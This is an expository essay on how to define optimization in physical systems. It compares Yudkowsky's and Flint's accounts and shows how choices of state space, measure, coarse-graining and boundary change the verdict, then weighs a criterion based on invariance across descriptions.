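# Invariance across descriptions as a criterion for genuine optimization

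## What does it mean to call a physical system an optimizer?

In computer science, an optimizer is a program that searches possible solutions to a problem for one that scores well on some objective, such as keeping a delivery route short. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, also apply the word to physical systems such as a team of builders, a tree, a heating system with a thermostat, and perhaps even a ball rolling downhill. Each of these ends up in much the same state from many different starting points, but researchers still dispute whether that is enough to make something an optimizer. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail, which traces the danger of powerful AI systems to their ability to strongly optimize their environment, says the field has no accepted formal definition, only a sense that people know optimization when they see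 it.

To judge whether a physical system is an optimizer, someone first has to choose a *description* of it: which variables to record, how finely to distinguish their values, how to compare the sizes of sets of possibilities, and where the system stops and its surroundings begin. The answer, or *verdict*, can depend on these choices. One response is to call a system an optimizer only if the verdict stays the same across every description in some natural class. This idea has appeared in forum comments and in passing remarks in papers, but nobody seems to have developed it into an accepted definition yet. Evaluating it takes some vocabulary from physics and some familiarity with Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Alex Flint's accounts of optimization, on which much of the discussion builds.

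### A ball in a valley

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that a ball is in a valley 1,024 centimetres across, with a flat floor four centimetres wide in the middle. If we record the ball's position to the nearest centimetre, there are 1,024 possibilities. The set of all states a system can be in, under a given description, is its *state space*, or configuration space. The *dynamics* is the rule that takes each state to the next. For most real balls, the state has to include velocity as well as position, because a ball at rest halfway down the slope and a ball racing past the same spot go on to different places. But if long grass on the slopes slows the ball so much that its earlier speed makes no difference, position alone determines what happens next. The ball creeps downhill until it reaches the floor, and stops.

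We could record only which of sixteen strips, each 64 centimetres wide, contains the ball. *Coarse-graining* means grouping detailed states into blocks like this and treating each block as a single state. Physicists often do this with gases, since nobody tracks every molecule, and they call the detailed states microstates and the blocks macrostates. The blocks have their own dynamics. As Daniel C (2025) explains in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, the probability of passing from block A to block B is the fraction of the microstates in A that the underlying dynamics carry into B. If the ball moves eight centimetres a second, then eight of the 64 positions in a strip lead into the next strip each second, so the probability is one eighth. That figure is misleading if you know how long the ball has been in the strip, because a ball that has just arrived needs about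 eight seconds to cross. Coarse-graining discards the ball's position within the strip, and discarded information like this can matter for prediction.

A *measure* is a rule for assigning a size to a set of states. The simplest rule is counting, which gives the floor size 4 and the valley size 1,024. But one could instead count strips, or give more weight to the places where balls usually land. Counting fails when position varies continuously, because every stretch of ground contains infinitely many points, so something like length must replace it. Physicists also need a measure to define entropy, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of detailed states compatible with what one has recorded. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, point out that the standard Boltzmann and Gibbs-Shannon entropies require first choosing either particular large-scale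 variables or a probability distribution.

The *boundary* separates the system from its surroundings. One could draw it around the ball alone, the ball and the valley, or the ball, the valley, the grass and the air. The fundamental laws of physics are *reversible*, meaning that different states always lead to different states. The ball's 1,024 starting positions can still end up as four because the ball warms the grass and the air as it moves, and the exact motions of their molecules preserve a record of where it started. Daniel C makes the general point that optimization can lower the entropy of a subsystem but not the total entropy.

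### Yudkowsky's optimization power

The older of the two accounts puts a number on a result. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with an agent's preference ordering, which ranks possible outcomes from worse to better, and a measure on the space of outcomes. Take the outcome that actually occurred. Find the size of the set of outcomes that rank at least as high, and compare it with the size of the whole space:

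optimization power = log₂ (size of the whole space ÷ size of the set of outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

The result is in bits. Each additional bit halves the chance that a random draw from the space would have done as well.

If lower is better and the ball comes to rest on the valley floor, four of the 1,024 positions are at least as good as the ball's, counting its own. A random placement would do as well once in 256 tries on average, so the outcome scores log₂ 256 = 8 bits. If further west is better instead, and the ball's resting place is the 512th centimetre from the western edge, then 512 positions are at least as good and the score drops to 1 bit, even though the physical event is the same.

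So the number depends on whose preferences one uses, and a ball has none. Yudkowsky raises this difficulty himself, asking how anyone knows, after thirty coin flips, that some mind did not want precisely that string of heads and tails. He answers that one should posit a mind only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the total description of what one observes, and only if no better description avoids mentioning optimization. By that standard the ball presumably fails, since "it rolls downhill" already predicts its motion. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this test depends on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind, he notes, could model the brain as moving parts, and so might not need to treat even a human being as an optimizer.

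The preference ordering also determines which variables matter. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty, which by the second law of thermodynamics must go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so disorder has fallen in the variables that matter, although physical disorder overall has not. He argues that if preferences did not separate what matters from what doesn't, the second law would rule out optimization entirely.

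He also claims that a highly optimized event is strong evidence that an optimizer was at work. A commenter on the post objected that if any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though chance would produce something as good only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right, because the size of the target measures how surprising a result is under chance, and inferring an optimizer also requires an estimate of what an optimizer would have done.

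### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization by how a whole system behaves over time, without reference to preferences. Flint calls a system an *optimizing system* if it tends to evolve from any state in a large set, the *basin*, towards a smaller set, the *target set*, even when disturbed along the way.

Flint's opening example is a program that computes the square root of two by minimizing the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the square root of two. Starting from an estimate of 1.0, the program calculates the slope of the function at that point, multiplies it by a step size of 0.001, subtracts the result from the estimate, and repeats until the slope is almost zero. At 1.0 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004; after well over a thousand steps the estimate settles near 1.41421356. Flint is interested in what happens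 when somebody interferes. If a programmer uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 1.8 halfway through the run, the slope there is about 8.9, the next estimate is about 1.791, and the program eventually returns to the same answer. Most software does not recover like this. Overwriting a variable that a web server is using would probably cause a crash or a wrong reply.

Flint takes the basin to be every number that the computer can represent, but that is too large for the code as he prints it. An estimate of −1 leads to the negative root. An estimate of exactly zero stops the program at once because the slope there is zero. An estimate of 100 makes the correction so large that successive values grow without bound. Every starting point from just above zero to about 15.87 leads to the right answer, and so do some points outside that range. From −17, for example, the first correction overshoots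 to about 2.5, and the estimate then settles on the positive root. These cases are compatible with Flint's definition, which allows every basin an edge, but they show that the extent of a basin has to be worked out from the dynamics.

A ball in a valley also fits the definition, and is one of Flint's own examples. The basin is the whole valley, the target set is the floor, and a nudge partway down doesn't change where the ball ends up. Billiard balls moving on a table don't fit, since moving one of them changes the final arrangement. Neither does a satellite, which doesn't tend to return to its old orbit after a push.

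Flint asks only that the target set be small in comparison with the basin. It is convenient to have a figure for how small, and the obvious one is the *contraction*:

contraction = log₂ (size of the basin ÷ size of the target set)

For the valley this is log₂ (1,024 ÷ 4), or 8 bits. It matches the earlier result only by coincidence. If the valley sits in a flat plateau, so that the whole landscape has 4,096 positions, Yudkowsky's figure rises to 10 bits, because he measures the target against the whole space. The contraction is still 8 bits, because a ball on the plateau stays put and so the basin has not grown. For the square-root program, whose stopping rule accepts any estimate within about 0.6 billionths of the true root, the contraction measured by length is about 34 bits.

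The universe as a whole drifts towards disorder. Almost all of its possible configurations are already disordered, so the target set takes up nearly the entire basin and the contraction is close to zero. Flint concludes that the universe is either not an optimizing system or an extremely weak one.

According to a review posted with Flint's essay, his clause about disturbances is redundant, because a push that leaves the system inside the basin cannot, by definition, stop it from reaching the target. Without the clause, his definition reduces to the standard notion of an *attractor*, a set of states towards which a dynamical system settles. Flint acknowledges the similarity. The objection holds for any disturbance that the state space covers, such as moving the ball a metre to the left, but not for disturbances that it leaves out. Flint notes that the ball will not roll to the bottom if somebody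 changes its shape to a cube, and a state space consisting only of positions cannot represent that change. How much the clause adds therefore depends on how much of the world the state space includes.

### Why Flint does not name an optimizer

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree and grades systems by three features. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how severe they can be, before it stops heading for its target. Adding a robot programmed to bring the ball to the bottom of the valley lets the system cope with a barrier that would have defeated gravity alone, but also makes it vulnerable to a flipped bit in the robot's memory. *Duality* is how separable the part that does the optimizing is from the part being optimized. A robot moving a vase has high duality. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target.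 Altering a few memory cells will make the robot move the vase to another spot, whereas no tiny change will make the ball settle somewhere else.

Flint objects to the word "optimizer" because it implies that a system divides into an engine of optimization and an object being optimized. A tree in a sealed plot grows towards its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, but no part of it is clearly the optimizer. Natural selection explains how trees came about, but it is not at work inside the plot. DNA is a better candidate, but every cell carries its own copy, so altering one copy hardly matters, and a strand of DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the water and energy that the rest of the tree collects. Flint concludes that the tree does not divide into an engine and an object, although the system containing it clearly optimizes.

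Flint applies the same reasoning to two puzzles from Filan (2018), *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. Filan objects to definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity would be much lower without the system. By that standard, a bottle cap optimizes the amount of water in the bottle, and a person's liver optimizes their bank balance, since they couldn't earn money without it. Flint replies that the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so on his choice of basin, the basin and the target set are the same and the contraction is zero. He declines to say whether the liver is an optimizer. In his view, a person earning money and the economy around them together form an optimizing system that needs the liver, and asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan concluded instead that a good definition should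 refer to a system's internal workings, so that one could recognize an optimizer without running it. Flint's definition does not refer to internal workings, since it concerns only where a system goes.

An optimizing system need not be, or contain, an agent. Flint counts the tree as an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, whereas a robot with the goal of moving a ball to a particular place is an agent. Altair (2023), in *Draft introduction to optimization*, also treats optimization as the weaker notion, which includes balls rolling into basins, and agents as a subclass. Dovetail speaks of an optimizer only where the states of a system have some notion of location, so that the optimization can be attributed to a particular region. There is less agreement about what else an agent needs. The reviewer of Flint's essay proposes that agency is optimization plus learning. On this view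 an agent, unlike a ball in a valley, can steer any of a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in.

### What the definitions leave open

Neither account specifies which states to use. Yudkowsky takes the space of outcomes as given. Flint adds one restriction, that the analysis of a computer should begin from the physical configurations of its atoms rather than the numbers it manipulates, so that the system includes whatever does the optimizing. This does not settle how finely to distinguish those configurations, or which groups of them can be a target set. If any grouping is allowed, one can wait to see what a system does and then call that its target, which makes every system a perfect optimizer. Altair admits that his own framework has this problem.

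How to measure the size of a set is just as unsettled. Yudkowsky asks for a measure of how likely the outcomes would be without optimization, so someone has to decide what the world would have done by itself. Flint's definition uses "large" and "small", which presuppose a measure that he never specifies. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another Dovetail page, explains that a ranking of states is enough to tell whether a system is moving up the ranking, but comparing how strongly two systems optimize typically takes something more, such as a probability measure.

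Another difficulty is where to draw the system's boundary. Yudkowsky's measure presupposes an agent with identifiable preferences, but it may be impossible to find that agent without first drawing a boundary around it. Flint avoids this problem by treating the engine of optimization and the object being optimized as one closed system, but he still has to say where that system ends and how long to watch it. In his example, a tree grows in a sealed cube of soil and air a hundred metres on a side. Eventually the cube would run out of usable energy, and the tree and everything else in it would decay into a uniform gas. Flint suggests either supplying power from outside or judging the system only up to some fixed time, and he does not choose between them.

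## How can a new description of the same system change the verdict?

Flint does not specify how small a target set has to be. A commenter on his essay asked whether a system would still qualify if its target set had one state fewer than the whole space. In a space of 1,024 states, that system would have a contraction of about 0.0014 bits. Deciding whether a system qualifies requires a threshold. This section uses one bit for illustration, which means that the target set may take up at most half of the basin. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the choice matters less than it might seem, because a new description can often move the contraction far above or below it.

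### Adding variables

Enlarging the state space is the easiest way to raise the figure. Another commenter on Flint's essay imagined adding dummy dimensions to any system, meaning unrelated variables that reset to zero after every time step. Each one enlarges the basin but not the target set, so with enough of them any system looks like an extremely powerful optimizer.

A steel plate engraved with a four-digit binary number has sixteen possible states and stays in whichever one it is in. The basin and the target set both contain all sixteen, so the contraction is log₂ (16 ÷ 16), or 0 bits. Adding ten binary dummy variables that reset to zero at each step gives 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 combined states. After one step, only the sixteen with every dummy at zero remain, so the contraction is log₂ (16,384 ÷ 16), or 10 bits. A thousand dummies would give 1,000 bits. The enlarged system also recovers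 from disturbances, because a dummy set to one returns to zero a step later.

The commenter's construction probably describes a different system, not the plate. Sixteen of the new states correspond to conditions the plate can be in, and the other 16,368 correspond to none. If "dummy" were just a name for some quantity that is always zero, there would be no states in which it equals one, and without those states the contraction would be 0 bits again. The ten bits therefore depend on the claim that these variables could have had other values, which is false for the plate.

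Extra variables can also describe real components. Suppose somebody solders ten small capacitors to the back of the plate, each of which loses its charge within a second. The mathematics is identical, but the ten bits now describe something physical, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the state space and its rule alone. Admitting only the states that a system reaches unaided would not help either, because it would exclude states that matter. Flint's square-root program, started at 1.0, reaches 1.8 only if a programmer puts it there, and its recovery from that interference is his main reason for calling it an optimizing system.

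The commenter also gave a less contrived example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. The contraction is 8 bits if the variable takes up eight bits of memory and 64 bits if it takes up 64, although the second task hardly seems harder than the first. The commenter considered using Occam's razor to choose the simplest state space that will serve. That would remove the dummies, but the commenter expected the result to still depend on the observer's prior assumptions, and hoped, without much confidence, that different observers might at least agree to within a constant. Some researchers who study how optimization relates to expected utility instead treat the state space as the set of possibilities that some agent has in mind. On that reading, nobody has a reason to add the dummies. These researchers accept that this makes every verdict relative to an agent's view of the world.

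Leaving out real states can mislead as much as adding fictitious ones. One reader of Flint's essay objected that his choice of basin determines the verdict on the capped bottle of water, and imagined a special cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Such a cap would need a power source, because a passive one would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Say the bottle holds one litre and stands in a sealed cupboard of 1,024 litres. A state space that covers only the inside of the bottle cannot represent the difference between the special cap and an ordinary one, so both score 0 bits. If the state space covers the whole cupboard, the ordinary cap still scores 0 bits, but the special cap scores 10 bits for every molecule, since each can start anywhere in the 1,024 litres and ends up in the one litre inside the bottle.

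### Choosing a measure

Even when the set of states is fixed, one still has to choose how to measure the size of its subsets. Suppose a quantity x lies between 0 and 1 and halves every second, and the target set runs from 0 to 0.01. Starting from 1, x enters the target set in the seventh second, so the basin is the whole interval. If size means length, the basin is 100 times as large as the target set, and the contraction is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

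Someone else might record y, the tenth root of x. Each value of x corresponds to exactly one value of y, and larger values of x correspond to larger values of y, so this record is as complete as the other. But the tenth root of 0.01 is about 0.631, so in terms of y the target set runs from 0 to 0.631 and fills most of the basin. The contraction is log₂ (1 ÷ 0.631), or 0.66 bits, and a system that easily passed the one-bit threshold now fails it. The system still behaves the same way, with y falling by about 6.7 per cent each second while x falls by half, and y still enters its target set in the seventh second. Recording the tenth power of x instead would have given 66.4 bits.

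The same difficulty arises with quantities more ordinary than tenth roots, such as distance and volume. For example, a moth in a spherical room with a lamp at the centre might always end up within a tenth of the room's radius of the lamp, wherever it starts. Measured by distance from the lamp, the contraction is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Measured by volume, it is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because a sphere with a tenth of the radius has a thousandth of the volume.

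Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, but its usual version for continuous quantities, *differential entropy*, has the same problem. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the dynamics squeeze that range evenly into the target set, the differential entropy drops by 6.64 bits for x and by 0.66 bits for y. *Relative entropy* avoids this by comparing a distribution with a fixed reference distribution. It gives the same answer in every coordinate system, but someone has to choose the reference distribution.

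Much the same is true of contraction. If we define the size of a set of y-values as the length of the corresponding set of x-values, the stretch from 0 to 0.631 has size 0.01, and the contraction is 6.64 bits again. The figure changed because the person using y measured length in y, and so switched to a different measure without saying so. Renaming the states would not have changed it by itself.

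Counting states, which fails for continuous quantities, can also mislead in finite spaces. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that a system may have been likely to be in a small set of states anyway. If 100 out of 1,000 states have a combined probability of 90 per cent, a system that moves into those 100 states has a contraction of 3.3 bits by counting but only 0.15 bits by probability. The post concludes that probability is the relevant measure, and that counting states tacitly assumes they are all equally likely.

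If we measure a target's size by the probability that the system will in fact reach it, the valley floor is a very large target, because the ball is almost certain to get there. The contraction is then close to zero, and a more reliable optimizer scores worse. The researchers who tie state spaces to agents noticed this puzzle in Flint's definition. A reader suggested using the probability the target would have if there were no agent, or if the agent acted at random. The researchers agreed that this might work, but doubted that there is always a principled way to say what would have happened without the agent. For the ball, it is unclear even what to remove, since without the slope there would be no valley.

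Another comment on Flint's essay asks whether a metal bar is an optimizer, since a bar with hot and cold patches always settles to a uniform temperature. The answer depends on the measure, which sets how much weight each state gets. Suppose a bar has two halves and contains 1,000 packets of heat, each of which wanders between the halves at random. If we record only how many packets are in the left half, there are 1,001 possible states. We call the bar even if the left half has between 450 and 550 packets, which covers 101 states. If every state has equal weight, the contraction is log₂ (1,001 ÷ 101), or 3.3 bits. But far more arrangements of the packets produce an even split than a lopsided one. If we weight each state by its number of arrangements, the even states have about 99.86 per cent of the total weight and the contraction is roughly 0.002 bits. Flint's treatment of the universe corresponds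 to the second calculation, while a person who thinks in temperatures might naturally make the first.

### Grouping states into blocks

The metal bar also shows that coarse-graining involves a choice of measure, but coarse-graining can change the verdict even apart from that choice, for example by hiding a contraction. The ball in the valley has a contraction of 8 bits when we record its position to the nearest centimetre. If we record its position in 64-centimetre strips, the four-centimetre floor lies across the border between the two middle strips, so sixteen strips narrow to two and the contraction is 3 bits. If we record only whether the ball is in the western or eastern half, the floor touches both halves and the contraction is zero. The ball still creeps downhill, but it never leaves the half it started in.

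Coarse-graining can also produce a contraction where the detailed states have none. Imagine a row of four binary digits, (x, e₁, e₂, e₃), that rotates by one place at every step, so that the next state is (e₁, e₂, e₃, x). We care about x and treat the other three digits as its surroundings. Suppose that all three start at zero. If x starts at 1, the row goes through these states:

| Step | x | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
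|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If x starts at 0, every digit stays at 0. Whatever its starting value, x is 0 after each of the first three steps and returns to that value at the fourth. Someone who saw only x during those three steps would report that two possible states had narrowed to one, a contraction of 1 bit, which just meets the threshold.

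Meanwhile the full state never contracts. Rotation is one-to-one, since rotating the other way recovers the previous row, so different rows always lead to different rows. The old value of x has moved to e₃. Daniel C's explanation of Maxwell's demon describes the same kind of transfer. The demon is an imaginary being that opens and closes a small door so that all the molecules of a gas collect on one side of a box. Daniel C points out that it must record where each molecule started, because the final arrangement of the gas would otherwise fit more than one past, so it can continue only while it has free memory. In the row of digits, the zeros in the surroundings are the free memory. If the surroundings start as (0, 0, 1), x stays at 0 for two steps and then becomes 1.

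The apparent optimization depends both on leaving out the surroundings and on what we assume about them. If all sixteen rows are equally likely at the start, x is 1 in half of them at every step, so there is never any contraction in x. Daniel C's rule for the probability of passing between blocks then models x as a fair coin tossed afresh at each step. This model is also wrong, because it gives x only an even chance of having its original value after four steps, although x always returns to that value by then. A third observer who recorded only how many of the four digits are 1 would see no change, because rotation never changes that number.

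With a thousand surrounding zeros and one step a second, x would stay at 0 for nearly seventeen minutes, and someone who watched for only fifteen would have no reason to doubt that the change was permanent. The heat from a ball rolling down a grassy slope spreads among vastly more than a thousand molecules, and nobody expects it to gather again and push the ball back up. *Defining optimization* notes that the laws of physical systems often make every trajectory eventually spread out over the state space. This seems to rule out optimization, yet we regularly observe behaviour that looks like it. The page suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory.

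Thermodynamics has long relied on arbitrary coarse-graining. To explain how a gas settles into equilibrium, physicists often divide its *phase space*, the space of all possible positions and velocities of its molecules, into cells and ignore differences within a cell. *Convergence, and lack of convergence, of phase space distributions to microcanonical equilibrium* (2024) argues that this division has no good physical motivation. The paper defines a generalized coarse-graining without cells and proves that the distribution over states approaches equilibrium under it, provided that the dynamics mix the states strongly enough. For such systems, a result that seemed to need an arbitrary division therefore holds without one.

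The philosophical paper *reversible thermodynamics* distinguishes two versions of the second law. The first is that entropy does not decrease. According to the paper, this is true only relative to a coarse-graining, and someone with finer control over the system than the coarse-graining allows can violate it. In the rotating row, a person who can read e₃ and swap it with x can restore the lost value after a single step. The second version is that no process that returns to its starting point can have as its only effect to convert heat into work, or to move heat from a cold body to a hotter one. The paper treats this version as absolute, since it holds without any coarse-graining. This gives some hope of finding a notion of optimization that does not depend on the choice of blocks, although it does not show what that notion would be.

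### Numbers or atoms

A computer running a program can be described as a sequence of numbers or as a collection of atoms. Flint discusses this choice for gradient descent, the method his square-root program uses. In the numerical description, the state is the current estimate, and the update rule serves as a law of nature. In the physical description, the state is the arrangement of all the computer's atoms. The target set contains every arrangement in which the memory cells hold the right answer, and the basin contains every arrangement in which a working computer is running the program.

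Flint insists on the physical description so that whatever does the optimizing is part of the system. The numerical description of gradient descent nearly leaves it out, because an estimate does not update itself. The danger is clearer with a robot that puts a vase on a shelf, wherever the vase starts. If we took the vase's position as the state and "the vase moves to the shelf" as the rule, the vase alone would satisfy the definition of an optimizing system, and the robot would not appear in the analysis.

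The two descriptions also differ on whether the system is retargetable. In the numerical description, one can disturb only the estimate, and the program always returns to the root from nearby. In the physical description, one can also disturb the code. Computers store the sign of a number as a single bit, so flipping one bit would change the step size from 0.001 to −0.001. From an estimate of 1.0, the next value would then be 0.996 instead of 1.004, and the estimate would sink towards zero, where the function has a peak. The system therefore seems to have a fixed target if we record only the estimate, but recording the atoms shows that one tiny change can replace that target.

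One commenter on Flint's essay thought the definition's main weakness was that not every optimizer works by repeated steps. To minimize (x − 3)², a program can set the slope, 2x − 6, to zero, solve for x, and print 3. It makes no initial estimate, so the numerical description has no basin. Another reader replied that the computer itself still has an initial state and follows a path through its possible configurations. The first commenter answered that the initial states might not overlap with the target set at all, in which case the target would not be a smaller part of the basin. The program also can't recover from interference with its working, as gradient descent can. If someone changes the 6 to an 8 halfway through, it prints 4, because no later step corrects the error. It would therefore probably fail Flint's test in the physical description, although it is an optimizer in the computer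 scientist's sense.

A description in terms of atoms also depends on numbers. To pick out the arrangements in which memory holds the square root of two, Flint has to know which physical conditions of the memory cells stand for which number. Someone who read each 0 as a 1 and each 1 as a 0 would pick out different arrangements. The physical description therefore puts all arrangements that encode the same estimate into one block, and this coarse-graining comes from the numerical description. Without some such grouping, the program would not count as converging on anything, since reversible dynamics keep different detailed states of the sealed computer different.

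### Relabellings, coarse-grainings and extensions

These changes of description fall into three groups, according to how the old states correspond to the new ones. In a *relabelling*, each old state corresponds to exactly one new state and vice versa, as with x and its tenth root. It neither loses nor adds information, and it doesn't change the contraction as long as the measure carries over to the new names. A *coarse-graining* assigns many old states to each new one, as in going from a row of four digits to its first digit or from centimetres to strips. An *extension* adds states that the old description could not represent, as the dummy variables and the capacitors do. Moving a system's boundary outwards to include more of its surroundings is usually an extension too.

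Extensions often undo coarse-grainings. Adding e₁, e₂ and e₃ to a description that contained only x is an extension, and dropping them again is a coarse-graining. So a rule that permits every coarse-graining connects many of the same pairs of descriptions as a rule that permits every extension, but in the opposite direction. A change of measure differs from all of these because it can leave the states unchanged. The tenth-root example combined a relabelling with a change of measure, and only the change of measure caused the problem.

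Work on the strength of optimization already assumes that some relabellings should make no difference. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. Doubling all the numbers, or adding five to each, leaves the agent's choices unchanged. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore calls any measure of optimization "very questionable" if such a change would alter it, and reports that Altair ran into this problem when he tried to define optimization by how fast utility rises. One alternative in the post is to subtract the worst outcome's utility from every outcome's, then take the share of the expected total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best one contributes 3 out of 6, or half. Multiplying the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change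 that share.

Extending the list of possible outcomes does change the verdict. Suppose we add a fifth outcome worth −97, with negligible probability. Measured from this new worst case, the four original outcomes are worth 97, 98, 99 and 100, so the best contributes 100 of the total 394, or about a quarter. The agent, its options and the outcome it achieved are the same as before.

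## What would a criterion of invariance across descriptions say?

The ball in the valley scores 8 bits if we record its position to the nearest centimetre and 0 bits if we record only which half of the valley it is in. Under a criterion of invariance, we would check whether the verdict is the same across a whole class of descriptions, rather than choose between these scores. The formal statement below and its short proofs and worked examples are reconstructions.

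### Stating the criterion

A description supplies a state space, a rule for how the states change, a measure and a boundary. Under a given description, the verdict is yes if we can find a basin and a target set such that the system moves from anywhere in the basin into the target set, stays there, recovers from disturbances, and has a contraction of at least one bit. Otherwise the verdict is no. Let D be the *admissible class*, the set of descriptions whose verdicts have to agree. Then:

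a system is an optimizer relative to D if and only if the verdict is yes under every description in D

D has to contain at least one description. Any claim about every member of an empty class is trivially true, so every system would pass if D were empty.

This rule gives the same answer, "not an optimizer", to systems that fail everywhere and to systems that fail under only one description. A third outcome separates them:

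| Verdicts across D | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes under every description | Optimizer | The ball, with D containing position by centimetre and position by 64-centimetre strip |
| No under every description | Not an optimizer | The engraved plate, with D containing all four digits and the first digit only |
| Yes under some, no under others | Undetermined | The metal bar, with D containing equal weights and weights by number of arrangements |

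*Certifying Learned Variables* (Freeborn 2026) proposes a rule of similar form for a different problem. Machine learning programs can find quantities that predict how a material behaves, and physicists want to know whether such a quantity is part of the physics of the system, as temperature is, or only correlates with something that is. The quantity passes Freeborn's test only if its relation to the behaviour holds after every change that physical theory says should make no difference. Otherwise it is a *proxy*. One of Freeborn's illustrations is a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, so it would fail on a wolf photographed indoors.

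Freeborn also considers what to do when nobody knows which changes belong on the list. His example is softness, a number that a program computes from the arrangement of a particle's neighbours in a liquid that is turning to glass. In simulations, about 90 per cent of the particles about to shift had positive softness. But no accepted theory settles which changes this relation should survive, so Freeborn suspends judgement on whether softness is a proxy. The same caution applies to optimizers. If the descriptions in D disagree, "undetermined" is a definite finding about the system relative to D, but we have no finding until we have settled on D.

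### Why D cannot contain every description

If D contained every possible description, no system would qualify. In the finest description of a closed system with finitely many states and reversible dynamics, different states always lead to different states. If every state in the basin has moved into the target set after some time, a basin of a thousand states has become a thousand different states, all in the target set. The target set is therefore at least as large as the basin, and the contraction cannot exceed zero.

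Giving the states unequal weights, so that the thousand states at the end count for less than the thousand at the start, can avoid this only temporarily. A reversible system with finitely many states eventually returns to its starting state, so a target set that it never leaves must include that state. The target set then contains the whole basin, and no choice of weights can make it smaller than the basin. For continuous mechanical systems, the counting argument is replaced by Liouville's theorem, which states that the dynamics of an isolated system preserve volume in phase space.

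The fundamental laws of physics are reversible, and we can enlarge almost any system until it is nearly closed. A tree in a sealed plot, with every atom of the soil and air included, therefore fails at the finest level, as the steel plate does.

Even more systems fail under the coarsest description, which puts every state into a single block. The basin and the target set can then only be that block, so the contraction is 0 bits for any system, closed or open.

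Excluding these two extremes does not solve the problem, because a grouping between them can cause the same problem. For example, one block could contain the four westernmost positions in the valley and another the remaining 1,020, including the floor. The ball always ends up in the larger block. If a block's size is the number of positions it contains, the contraction is log₂ (1,024 ÷ 1,020), or about 0.006 bits. Anyone can do the same to another system by merging its target set with nearly all of its basin.

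The opposite rule would call a system an optimizer if it counts as one under at least one description. If we may add variables, this rule accepts everything, because enough dummy variables will give even the steel plate a large contraction. If we may not, it rejects the plate, because the plate never changes, however we group its states. But it still accepts cases like the row of rotating digits, for as long as the surrounding zeros last. A useful D must therefore include more than one convenient description, but not every description.

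### Larger classes accept fewer systems

Adding descriptions to D can remove systems from the list of optimizers but never add any, because a system that gets a yes under every description in the larger class also gets a yes under every description in the smaller one. The same reasoning applies to the list of systems that get a no under every description. The undetermined group can therefore grow but never shrink.

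For example, the ball counts as an optimizer if D contains centimetres and 64-centimetre strips, but its status becomes undetermined once we add the description by halves. Adding more descriptions cannot reverse this. The plate's status becomes undetermined as soon as we allow dummy variables.

Geometry works similarly. Suppes, in *The Principle of Invariance with Special Reference to Perception*, credits the nineteenth-century mathematician Felix Klein with making invariance prominent in geometry through his view that one could start from the transformations themselves. If we only shift and rotate figures, lengths and angles stay the same and parallel lines stay parallel. If we may also stretch figures in one direction, lengths and angles can change, but parallel lines still stay parallel. Each class of transformations has its own geometry, and a larger class preserves fewer properties.

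Klein's scheme does not require any one of these classes to be correct, but a definition of optimization does seem to need a correct class, or at least a defensible one. Otherwise anybody could disqualify a system by adding a description under which it fails. The reasons for choosing the class of descriptions D therefore have to be independent of which systems it would count as optimizers.

### Invariance as a mark of objectivity

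In *Invariances* (2001), the philosopher Robert Nozick based a general theory of objectivity on invariance. He argued that a fact is objective if it stays the same under every admissible transformation, where "admissible" plays the same role as D. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Nozick began from three familiar marks of an objective fact. People can access it in different ways, such as by sight and touch or in different laboratories, they can agree about it, and it holds regardless of what anyone believes, wants or measures. Nozick claimed that invariance explains why these marks occur together.

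Nozick's main example comes from special relativity. Suppose two events are five years and three light-years apart according to one observer. A second observer, who travels at a steady speed and is present at both events, finds them four years apart and in the same place. If each observer squares the time and subtracts the square of the distance, the first gets 25 − 9 = 16 and the second gets 16 − 0 = 16. Nozick held that physicists treat this combined quantity as more objective than time or distance alone. In this analogy, descriptions correspond to observers, the contraction corresponds to time or distance, and the verdict would correspond to the quantity on which all observers agree.

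The reviewer rejects the theory. Relativity makes distance depend on the observer's state of motion, but anyone can measure the distance a given observer would find, and it does not depend on anybody's mind. So something can vary between observers without being subjective. This seems right, and it affects how to read the third outcome. The quantity x scores far more bits than its tenth root, but each score is a fact about the system and a stated measure. Disagreement within D shows at most that "optimizer", like "moving", is incomplete until someone says relative to what.

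Nozick observes that a bottle keeps its shape and colour when we move it. In another objection, the reviewer replies that the bottle also keeps its position when we dent or paint it, so by the same reasoning position would be objective and shape would not. This objection is weaker against the criterion for optimizers than against Nozick's theory, because the criterion varies only the description and keeps the system the same. It is stronger for extensions, which can turn one system into another, as soldering capacitors to the steel plate does.

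Another objection is that invariance is too easy to achieve. A person's political convictions would be the same if a grain of sand on Mars were in another place, but that does not make them objective. Similarly, if D contained only centimetres, inches and yards, almost any verdict would be invariant, and we would learn very little from the agreement.

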